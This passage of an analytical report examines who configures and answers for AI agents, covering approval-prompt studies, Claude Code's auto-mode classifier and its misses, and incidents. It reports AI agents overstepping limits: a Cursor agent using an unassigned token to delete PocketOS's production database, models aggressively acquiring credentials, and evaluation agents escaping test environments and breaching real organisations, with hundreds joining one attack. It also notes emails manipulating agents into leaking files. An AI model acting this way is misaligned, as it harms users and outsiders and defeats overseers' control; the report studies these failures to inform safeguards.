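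Websites could respond by offering agents a better interface, such as an MCP server. With one, an airline could let an agent search for flights freely but hold any booking until the customer confirms it. An agent that uses the ordinary website with the customer's login can do almost anything the customer can do there, including things the airline would never have offered as a tool.

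## What is left for deployers and users to decide?

For most finished products, buyers and users still make about six decisions after other companies have trained the model, written the scaffolding and built the tools. For example, a customer decides whether to give an agent her airline login, which it needs to book flights through the airline's ordinary website.

| Choice | A possible answer in the expense case | What may limit the choice |
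| --- | --- | --- |
| The task | File travel claims, but never approve them | The tools that the product offers |
| Data and accounts | The expense system and one folder on the shared drive, but no email | The kinds of permission that each tool provider sells |
| The event that starts the agent | A request from the employee, or any receipt that arrives by email | The events that the product can detect |
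| Who approves what | The employee confirms claims over $100, and her manager those over $1,000 | Whether the agent can wait, and what the request for approval shows |
| Who watches the logs | Someone in finance reads a sample every week | What the product records |
| What outsiders learn | Emails to hotels state that an AI system wrote them | Whether the product can add such a notice |

A freelancer who files her own expenses makes all six choices. In a company, the employer usually makes most of them in advance, and the employee only describes the task and answers requests for approval.

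### Setting up an agent in Copilot Studio

Suppose a finance manager wants an agent that files a claim whenever an employee emails a receipt. Her company uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

The company's administrators have made some choices before she starts. They divide Copilot Studio into compartments that Microsoft calls environments (a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this report). According to Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy*, each compartment determines where an agent's data are stored, who can build or edit the agent, which connections to other systems it may use, and how the company separates testing from live work. Administrators can also use data policies to restrict which agents may start on their own, according to Microsoft's security documentation.

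The finance manager then writes the instructions, chooses the tools and adds a trigger, which is an event that starts the agent. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, she opens the Triggers section, picks an event and supplies login details if the trigger needs them. When a receipt arrives, the trigger sends the agent a message with information about the event, and the agent chooses what to do without needing anyone at a keyboard. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* also describes a timer that starts an agent every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, which is far more runs than the finance manager could read through.

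It is easy to overlook whose login a trigger uses, but it matters a lot. *Add an event trigger* says that a trigger can use only the account of the agent's "maker", and Microsoft's training material warns that triggers use the creator's credentials. The agent may therefore be able to open files that the finance manager can read but the employee can't, and a cleverly worded email might get it to pass some of them on. cloudscout.one's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, announces an option that lets each user of a shared agent supply her own credentials from June 2025. That option is safer here where it is available, but the finance manager has to know about it and understand why she needs it.

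Copilot Studio also has an activity view. Microsoft's 2024 release plan describes it as a way to track which actions an agent called and why, but someone has to open the view to see this information.

### People direct the design, but the agent often runs alone

The finance manager's experience fits Staufer and colleagues' finding that people direct the design of agents in enterprise products, but the finished agents often run at L3 to L5. Eight of the 13 platforms offer an AI assistant to help with design, at L1 or L2. For six products, including Copilot Studio, Staufer and colleagues describe deployed agents that carry out tasks without human involvement.

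Low autonomy during design is therefore a poor guide to how much control anyone has later. The finance manager may think carefully about every box on the canvas, but she has to foresee the problems. If she forgets that some hotels bill in yen, the agent may apply her 100-dollar rule to yen amounts for weeks. An employee using a chat assistant would probably notice the mistake on the first claim.

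Products differ in how much they help customers constrain their agents. Seven document guardrails but no sandbox. A customer using one of these might set up a guardrail that blocks messages with bank details, but if it misses one, she can't count on anything else to stop the message. She can partly make up for this by giving the agent an account with few permissions, which is the main way Breeze constrains its agents.

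Enterprise customers also have the least public information. Staufer and colleagues found none for 66% of the safety-related fields on enterprise products, compared with 44% on chat applications. A large customer may learn more in private before it signs a contract, but a small one probably won't.

Platforms also tend to leave it to the customer to tell outsiders that they are dealing with an AI system. If the expense agent emails a hotel to ask for a missing invoice, the clerk may think the employee wrote the message. Unlike Microsoft, the employer can know who will receive such emails, so it makes some sense to let the employer decide. But a platform could add a notice to every outgoing message and let customers remove it. Recipients would then be told even if the employer had never thought about the question. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for disclosure in 21 of the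 30 agents they studied, so with many products the clerk may not be told simply because nobody made a decision, and she has no setting to change that herself.

### Does approval by users work as a safeguard?

Claude Code users approved 93% of manual permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or prompts, or the period covered. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%, also without describing the sample, so the two figures don't establish that the rate rose.

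A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. To find out whether approval works, someone has to slip in a request that users should reject.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the result to justify a product change. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it measured, which might have made them more careful than usual.

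Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a better result from people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Their prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so there was less routine clicking to dull their attention. Some of the approvals were reasonable. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but many travellers would welcome.

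Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance, as a deployer would. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. They approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about. Perhaps having rules made them feel protected, but the experiment can't show that. The study had no institutional or employer sponsor and no ethics review, and Yan assigned some late participants to the rules group without randomising them.

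Professional developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey site Prolific. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Code review can miss an action such as reading a password file, because the action may leave no trace in the code. The answers are self-reported, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

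Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that more warnings would fix the problem, though it doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless.

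Part of the difficulty is what users see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but lets the agent run whatever is in that file. A user could read the file first, but hardly anyone will do that hundreds of times a day.

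*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites computer security research from 2012 in which few users paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and a 2010 finding that people accept consent boxes that look like familiar boilerplate. It also cites evidence that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste or method rather than danger, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to questions they can judge.

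### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded by asking users less often. In March 2026 it introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier based on a Claude model allows or blocks actions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that auto mode was at first available only on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and Team plans, and then on Enterprise plans after notifying administrators.

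Many actions, such as reading files and editing code inside the project, never reach the classifier. For the rest, it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This keeps persuasive text from the agent or a malicious web page away from the classifier. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

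In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In the March results, however, the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had switched off all the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed each action carefully.

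By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to step in when something looks wrong instead of approving actions in advance, which works well enough for mistakes they can undo.

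### How organisations run agents in production

Companies that build agents for their own use tend to limit the agents' autonomy. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), concentrates on 86 systems that were in production or being piloted. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies.

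| Question | Answers from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? | 60 systems | At most 10 for 68%; fewer than five for 47% |
| How do you check its output? | 31 systems | People 74%, another AI model 52%, fixed rules 42% (several answers possible) |
| Do you have a formal set of test tasks? | 20 teams | 75% don't; they rely on live comparisons, monitoring and users' feedback |
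| Does the agent follow a sequence that people laid down? | 20 teams | 80% do |
| Who mainly uses it? | 67 systems | The company's own employees 52%, outside customers 40%, other software 8% |

The interviews include examples of these limits. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report, and engineers decide how to respond. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. Some teams have a second model score each answer, send the doubtful ones to an expert and check a random sample of the rest. Teams also limit model upgrades, because a newer model can break instructions and tests written for the old one.

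These deployers were unusually well equipped, since 17 of the 20 teams had written their own scaffolding. The survey reached people mainly through events at Berkeley and professional networks, and the data are from 2025, before the latest models. Gifts from thirteen companies, including Google, IBM and SAP, which sell agents, supported the research. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as estimates for all companies.

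Anthropic's data cover more systems in less detail. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Claude made these judgements from single calls, and Anthropic often can't see whether the customer reviews the result later.

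Checking an agent's logs may be the choice people neglect most often. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did, although 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. Some employers may keep logs without telling their developers. But developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't report more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

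### Who should have to configure the agent?

One view is that deployers should be responsible for configuring the agent because they know the context. Only the employer knows that an intern is allowed to file claims but not approve them, or that the payroll folder is stored next to the travel policy. Anthropic urges its customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent and where they let it work. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed show that deployers can do this well, mostly with ordinary measures such as read-only access.

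Critics of this view argue that giving someone a choice without the knowledge or means to make it shifts blame to them without giving them control. The evidence on approvals mostly supports the critics. When an employee clicks "allow" on a command she can't interpret, the log records her consent, but the agent is hardly any safer. Deployers can be in the same position. A customer that buys one of the seven enterprise products without a documented sandbox can't simply switch one on, and if Breeze does something strange, the customer can't inspect the OpenAI model behind it. The contract may still make the customer responsible.

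Some choices belong to the employer that deploys an agent, and others to the company that builds it. The employer should decide which accounts the agent can use, what it may spend, who approves large claims and who reads the logs, because nobody upstream has the information to do so. It is reasonable to blame an employer that connects an expense agent to the payroll system for no reason, but much less reasonable to expect an employee to catch a disguised command on her sixtieth approval prompt of the day, or a small firm to make up for isolation that the product lacks. The agent builder can do more about both of these problems, and can do it for all its customers at once.

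The duty to configure also makes sense only if the product lets the customer carry it out. The finance manager could reasonably answer for her agent's access rights if, before launch, Copilot Studio showed her everything the agent's account can open. Wu and colleagues' respondents asked for this kind of help. In more than half of their answers about what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, they wanted agents to have firm limits, visible actions or mistakes that people can reverse.

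Auto mode moves a decision that users made badly to a classifier that Anthropic designs. Customers can still specify which systems the classifier should trust, add actions that it must never allow, or turn it off. But the classifier can't take over all of the user's work. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that kept within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked. Whether an extra step is welcome depends on what the user wanted, and the classifier made most of its mistakes in judging this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so each deployer has to decide which of its systems need that review.

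## Which choices mattered when agents caused damage?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking-management software to car-rental firms. PocketOS was the agent's deployer. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, had built the agent, and it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, stored the data and offered the interface that the agent used to delete it.

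Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a day later, when he was angry, had contacted lawyers and did not yet know whether he would get the data back. Railway engineer Abdelwahab gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive but has no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, although ABC asked both for comment.

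Reports disagree about the date of the incident. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that date was a Saturday. Leib's account implies Saturday, since it calls Sunday the day after the incident. Crane writes that it happened on a Friday, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Cursor* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April.

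### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed an access token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request. Crane says this request deleted the production data (the live records that PocketOS's customers depend on) and the backups attached to the volume in nine seconds.

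The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway still had another copy of the data because, as Abdelwahab explains, it keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who never set up backups themselves. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Leib reports, citing both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, that the restoration took about 30 minutes once Cooper got involved. Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full", so the lasting loss was probably small. Much of the harm came between Friday afternoon and Sunday, while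 the customer didn't know that a usable copy existed.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The rules it quoted are more useful. One of them forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover it. Crane concludes that such rules are only advisory, and that tools and tokens have to enforce the limits.

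### What each company could have done differently

The costs in this table are rough judgements from what each change would involve.

| Role | Choice it had made | Change that would have prevented or limited the loss | Likely cost | Who else it would have protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer (Anthropic) | Released Opus 4.6 after seeing it work round obstacles without asking | More training to stop and ask before using a credential that nobody had given it | High: new training and tests, and more interruptions for all users | Users of every product with this model, but not reliably |
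| Agent builder (Cursor) | Let the agent read files across the computer, and offered a mode that runs everything without asking | A check in code that holds destructive requests to outside services in every mode | Moderate: the check has to recognise such requests for many services, and will stop some harmless ones | Every Cursor user |
| Tool provider (Railway) | Carried out deletions through its programming interface at once, although deletions on its website waited 48 hours | The same 48-hour delay for both | Low: Railway already had the code, but must store deleted data for two more days | Every Railway customer with data in a volume, whoever or whatever deletes it |
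| Deployer (PocketOS) | Kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup apart from those attached to the volume | Moving the token, or copying the data to another company's storage every day | Low: some hours of work and a storage bill | PocketOS and its own customers |

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a test with more than a hundred coding scenarios, in which the model was more consistently cautious than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, about destructive actions such as deleting data volumes. Opus 4.5 did the grading. But the system card also describes tasks on a graphical interface that Anthropic had made impossible to complete as intended. In those tasks, Opus 4.6 frequently used workarounds that the user probably hadn't wanted, even when its standing instructions discouraged this. Earlier models had not done so.

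NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another of Anthropic's observations from internal pilot use, the model's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", which is close to what happened at PocketOS. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, Anthropic responded by changing the prompts in Claude Code. The change would not have reached people who used the same model through Cursor. Cursor could have written similar instructions, and Anthropic's tests suggest that they help. The model was noticeably safer in those tests when prompts told it to check with the user if unsure.

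**Cursor's** part is the hardest to judge. Cursor's *Terminal* describes the settings in place before the company changed them in late May. By default, the agent ran commands in a sandbox, where they could read files across the computer but contact only internet addresses on an approved list. Railway's address isn't on the default list, so the request should have failed.

PocketOS might have chosen the "Run Everything" mode or allowed more addresses, someone might have approved the command, or the sandbox might not have covered that computer. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a forum thread about another user's loss, a reply explains that commands on Windows did not yet have a sandbox. The published accounts of the PocketOS case don't settle which explanation is correct. PocketOS bears more of the responsibility if its user switched the sandbox off, and Cursor bears more if the sandbox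 was on and failed. A separate setting that stops the agent from deleting files would probably not have helped, because the data were on Railway's computers and the agent deleted them with a web request.

Cursor has since changed its defaults. Under the setting recommended since 29 May 2026, a classifier reviews calls that can't run in the sandbox, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Cursor warned that this review "is not a security boundary" because the classifier can make mistakes. On 1 October, the company added an option that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project, but left it off by default. This option could have kept the token out of reach only if the file containing it was outside the project. Abdelwahab says the file was on the user's machine, but Cybersecurity News reports that the agent found it in the codebase, where the option wouldn't apply.

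**PocketOS and Railway** disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's website didn't make the difference obvious and that the easiest way to get a token produced the broadest kind.

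Both may be right, because they mean different kinds of limit. Workspace, project and environment tokens are limited in where they work, whereas Crane wanted limits on what a token can do there. PocketOS needed its token to manage web addresses, probably those of its live service. A token confined to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume, so picking a narrower token from the list might not have prevented the loss.

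### Why the deletion delay stands out

Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost data in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume through the programming interface while trying to repair a fault. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions on the website. Railway's staff therefore knew that the two kinds of deletion worked differently. Nothing in the post suggests that an agent was involved, so a person could make the same mistake.

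Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway introduced a two-day grace period for volume deletions and also delayed the deletion of attached backups. Staff confirmed the grace period to customers in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum. If the grace period had existed in April, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane noticed the loss quickly and could have undone the deletion himself.

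Of the other changes, only an outside backup depends as little on the model or the user as the 48-hour delay does. But the delay protects only against the deletion of a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked Railway for the same rescue as PocketOS. Staff replied that these were "two very different scenarios". An agent with the database password could do as much harm as the one at PocketOS without deleting a volume, so the delay would not apply. Railway's documentation describes a backup that covers this case by continuously recording changes in separate storage, but the deployer has to switch it on.

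Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, which is an overstatement. The PocketOS agent didn't use any of the routes that Railway had designed for agents, and a safer route does little to protect a customer if an old token on the same computer still gives an agent access through another route.

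### What one case can't settle

At least two of the four changes would each have been enough to save the data, and the other two might have been. Several companies could therefore each have prevented the loss by choosing differently, and the table provides no basis for dividing the blame among them.

The changes also differ in how likely they were to prevent the deletion. Extra training would have made it less likely. An approval prompt might have stopped it, but few of Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command, and someone at PocketOS might well have clicked "allow" too. The right safeguard is also easier to pick when the route to the damage is already known. In March, Cursor would have had to choose which of many possible mistakes to check for.

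The case became famous because every safeguard failed. Crane's post had 6.8 million views within a week, but the public rarely hears about a sandbox blocking a bad request. Public incidents can show that a safeguard was missing or didn't work, but they are a poor guide to how often each kind of safeguard succeeds.

### When the boundary belongs to an evaluation contractor

Before releasing a model, its developer usually wants to know how well it can attack computer systems. One test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model tries to break into a mock system built for practice. The developer may hire another company to supply the exercise and the environment it runs in. This contractor then both evaluates the model and, like a deployer, decides what the agent can reach.

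Most of the safeguards in the PocketOS table are missing in such a test. Evaluators would learn little from a model that refused to attack, and a person can't approve each step across many thousands of runs. Preventing damage therefore depends almost entirely on the boundary between the test and the rest of the internet.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's evaluation environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, attributes the access to misconfigured test environments.

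The earliest incident dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor its partner seems to have recognised it at the time. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the sequence:

- On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic began to review the records of its evaluations. It saw signs of possible internet access and suspended all cyber evaluations the same day.
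- By 24 July, it had identified all three incidents.
- On 27 July, it told the affected organisations and the evaluation partner.

Two of the three breached organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

Anthropic therefore had the evidence in its records for up to three months, and found it in about a day once it looked. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the review covered more than 141,000 runs, of which three, or about one in 47,000, led to a break-in. Most of the runs may have had no route to the internet, so this rate isn't a useful estimate of the risk in a badly isolated test.

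The models had some influence even here. All three at first treated the real systems as part of the simulation. But *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they behaved differently once evidence emerged that the targets were real. Training a model to stop when a test no longer looks like a test could provide a second safeguard, but a fragile one, because the exercise gives the model a reason to treat everything it encounters as a target.

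Anthropic wrote that it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". The wording implies that others shared the responsibility, but the approach makes sense. Anthropic chose the partner, supplied the models and held the transcripts. The organisations that were broken into had no contract with Anthropic or its partner that would have let them ask how well the tests were isolated.

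### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review involved fewer companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had trained the models and was running them as agents in its own cyber evaluation. Because it was both model developer and deployer, there was little room for one firm to misunderstand what another had promised.

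OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely been responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but that boundary failed too.

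| | PocketOS | Anthropic's evaluations | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the boundary that failed? | Railway defined what the token could do; PocketOS decided where to keep it | The third party that supplied the environment, with Anthropic as its client | OpenAI |
| Who assumed that it held? | PocketOS | Anthropic, and apparently its partner | OpenAI |
| Who found out? | PocketOS, within minutes | Anthropic, up to three months later | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
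| Who suffered the damage? | PocketOS and its customers | Three outside organisations | Hugging Face |

PocketOS noticed quickly because its own service stopped working. In the two sets of tests, the agents harmed outsiders, so the companies running them had no outage to alert them and depended on their own monitoring or the victims'.

### Splitting the roles or joining them

At PocketOS, the division of roles left the relevant facts spread across three companies. Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 take tokens it had not been given for a task, Railway knew that its API deleted volumes immediately, and PocketOS knew that it had stored a token. Anyone with all three facts could have predicted the danger. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," and the other companies could have said something similar about the parts they didn't make.

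A single owner would have been more likely to put such facts together, but might still have missed them. Railway built both its website and its programming interface, but gave only one of them a delay. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence, because OpenAI could inspect almost everything involved and still learned of the attack after the victim did. When a company relies on a boundary it built, one mistaken belief about that boundary can affect the model's instructions, the monitoring and the decision to start the test.

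A company can fix problems faster in systems it owns. Anthropic could suspend its evaluations the day it saw the problem, and Railway could change its interface within a week. By contrast, Anthropic's reported fix for agents taking tokens went into its own coding agent, where it couldn't help Cursor's customers.

Separation also helps because one company's safeguard can survive another's mistake. PocketOS recovered its data from Railway's offsite backups, which did not depend on Claude's training, Cursor's settings or Crane's choice of token. An outside evaluator can be independent in the same way if it checks the developer's work. Anthropic's contractor was a separate company, but it supplied the boundary, and apparently neither side checked it well enough to notice the opening.

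These cases can't show whether dividing or combining roles leads to fewer failures, because nobody has counted the comparable systems that worked. They suggest that whoever relies on a boundary should test it rather than trust the assurances of whoever built it, whether that is another firm or another team in the same firm. The tests can be simple. Before a cyber evaluation, a tester can run an ordinary program inside the environment that tries to open an outside website. Crane could have learned what his token could do by trying it on an empty volume.

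## Who can make others change, and who can see enough to do it?

Crane could have tested his token on an empty volume, but he couldn't have retrained Claude or rewritten Cursor's sandbox. A company needs leverage to change a part that someone else controls. That leverage may come from controlling a component that many agents share, being able to refuse to supply or buy, or setting a standard that others have to meet.

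### Shared parts and standards

Railway used the most direct form of leverage when it delayed volume deletions by two days, which protected every customer without requiring agent builders to update anything. Model developers have similar power through training and live safeguards, and agent builders have it through the defaults they set.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that a mistake in a shared part spreads as easily as an improvement. Whoever controls the part can also decline to change it. OX Security could publish its objections to MCP's default, but it couldn't make Anthropic act on them.

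Standards can affect companies that share no components. The maintainers of MCP can require every server to validate its inputs, and a large customer can reject any product without a particular certificate. Buyers' demands seem to have worked for data security. Staufer and colleagues found no documented compliance standard for five of the 30 agents in their Index, and no safety framework for ten. One such compliance standard is SOC 2, in which an auditor reports on how a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often ask for proof of compliance before they sign a contract, which probably explains the difference, though Staufer and colleagues didn't examine the reasons.

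Customers can learn little from a data security certificate about whether an agent will stop at the right moment. HubSpot has several certifications for Breeze, and the firm PacketLabs has tested its defences, but HubSpot has not published the methods or results, so customers cannot find out what the test found.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

The best-documented refusal to supply involves Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's data. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and others. SpaceX was already training a model jointly with Cursor, and it completed its purchase of the company on 14 August for 60 billion dollars.

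Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff on 12 November, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and ruled out supplying any new models before then. OpenAI could end the contract because it had the right to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

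OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX, which now owns both Twitter and xAI, would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also cited a "new level of accountability" for how customers would use Astra, which it was about to release.

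OpenAI never carried out the cutoff, and on 12 November it extended Cursor's access without naming a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX then renamed the product Grok Build, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds Astra. The agreement also puts stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI hasn't said what these protections are, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

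OpenAI gave safety as part of its reason, saying that it uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure integrations are safe at scale. But developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys (codes that identify a paying customer's account), so the cutoff wouldn't have kept the models out of the editor. It would have given OpenAI a direct account with each of those developers, which helps with monitoring, and removed its models from the standard menu of a competitor's product. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market-research analysis, concluded that the decision made access to models a competitive tool and strengthened Codex.

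The new protections on outputs also suggest a commercial motive, because a company can use one model's answers to train another, and SpaceX was training a model with Cursor. OpenAI's August announcement didn't mention this worry, but if it was part of the problem, solving it protects OpenAI's lead at least as much as it protects the public. Musk also had a personal history with OpenAI, having sued it for $150 billion and lost in May. The dispute seems to have been mainly about competition, with safety a secondary concern.

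The reversal doesn't show whether the threat made anyone safer. If the new protections are strong, OpenAI used its leverage to reduce a risk, but if they are weak, it may simply have wanted the revenue. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public and that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centres, but nothing confirms either guess.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

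Anthropic's motive was clearer when it limited access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding agent, in June 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

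Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. But The American Bazaar (2025) reported that Windsurf already lacked direct access to Claude 4 on the day the model launched, when Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it. If capacity was short, some customer may have had to go without, and the reported purchase explains why it was Windsurf. Neither of the reasons Kaplan gave was about safety.

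Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to offer one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, fits a safety motive better than the restriction on Windsurf does. It restricts access because of a dangerous capability, whereas Windsurf was restricted because of who was expected to own it. This is only a rough test of motive, because a supplier can have safety reasons to distrust a particular customer, as OpenAI said it did.

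### What limits a supplier's power

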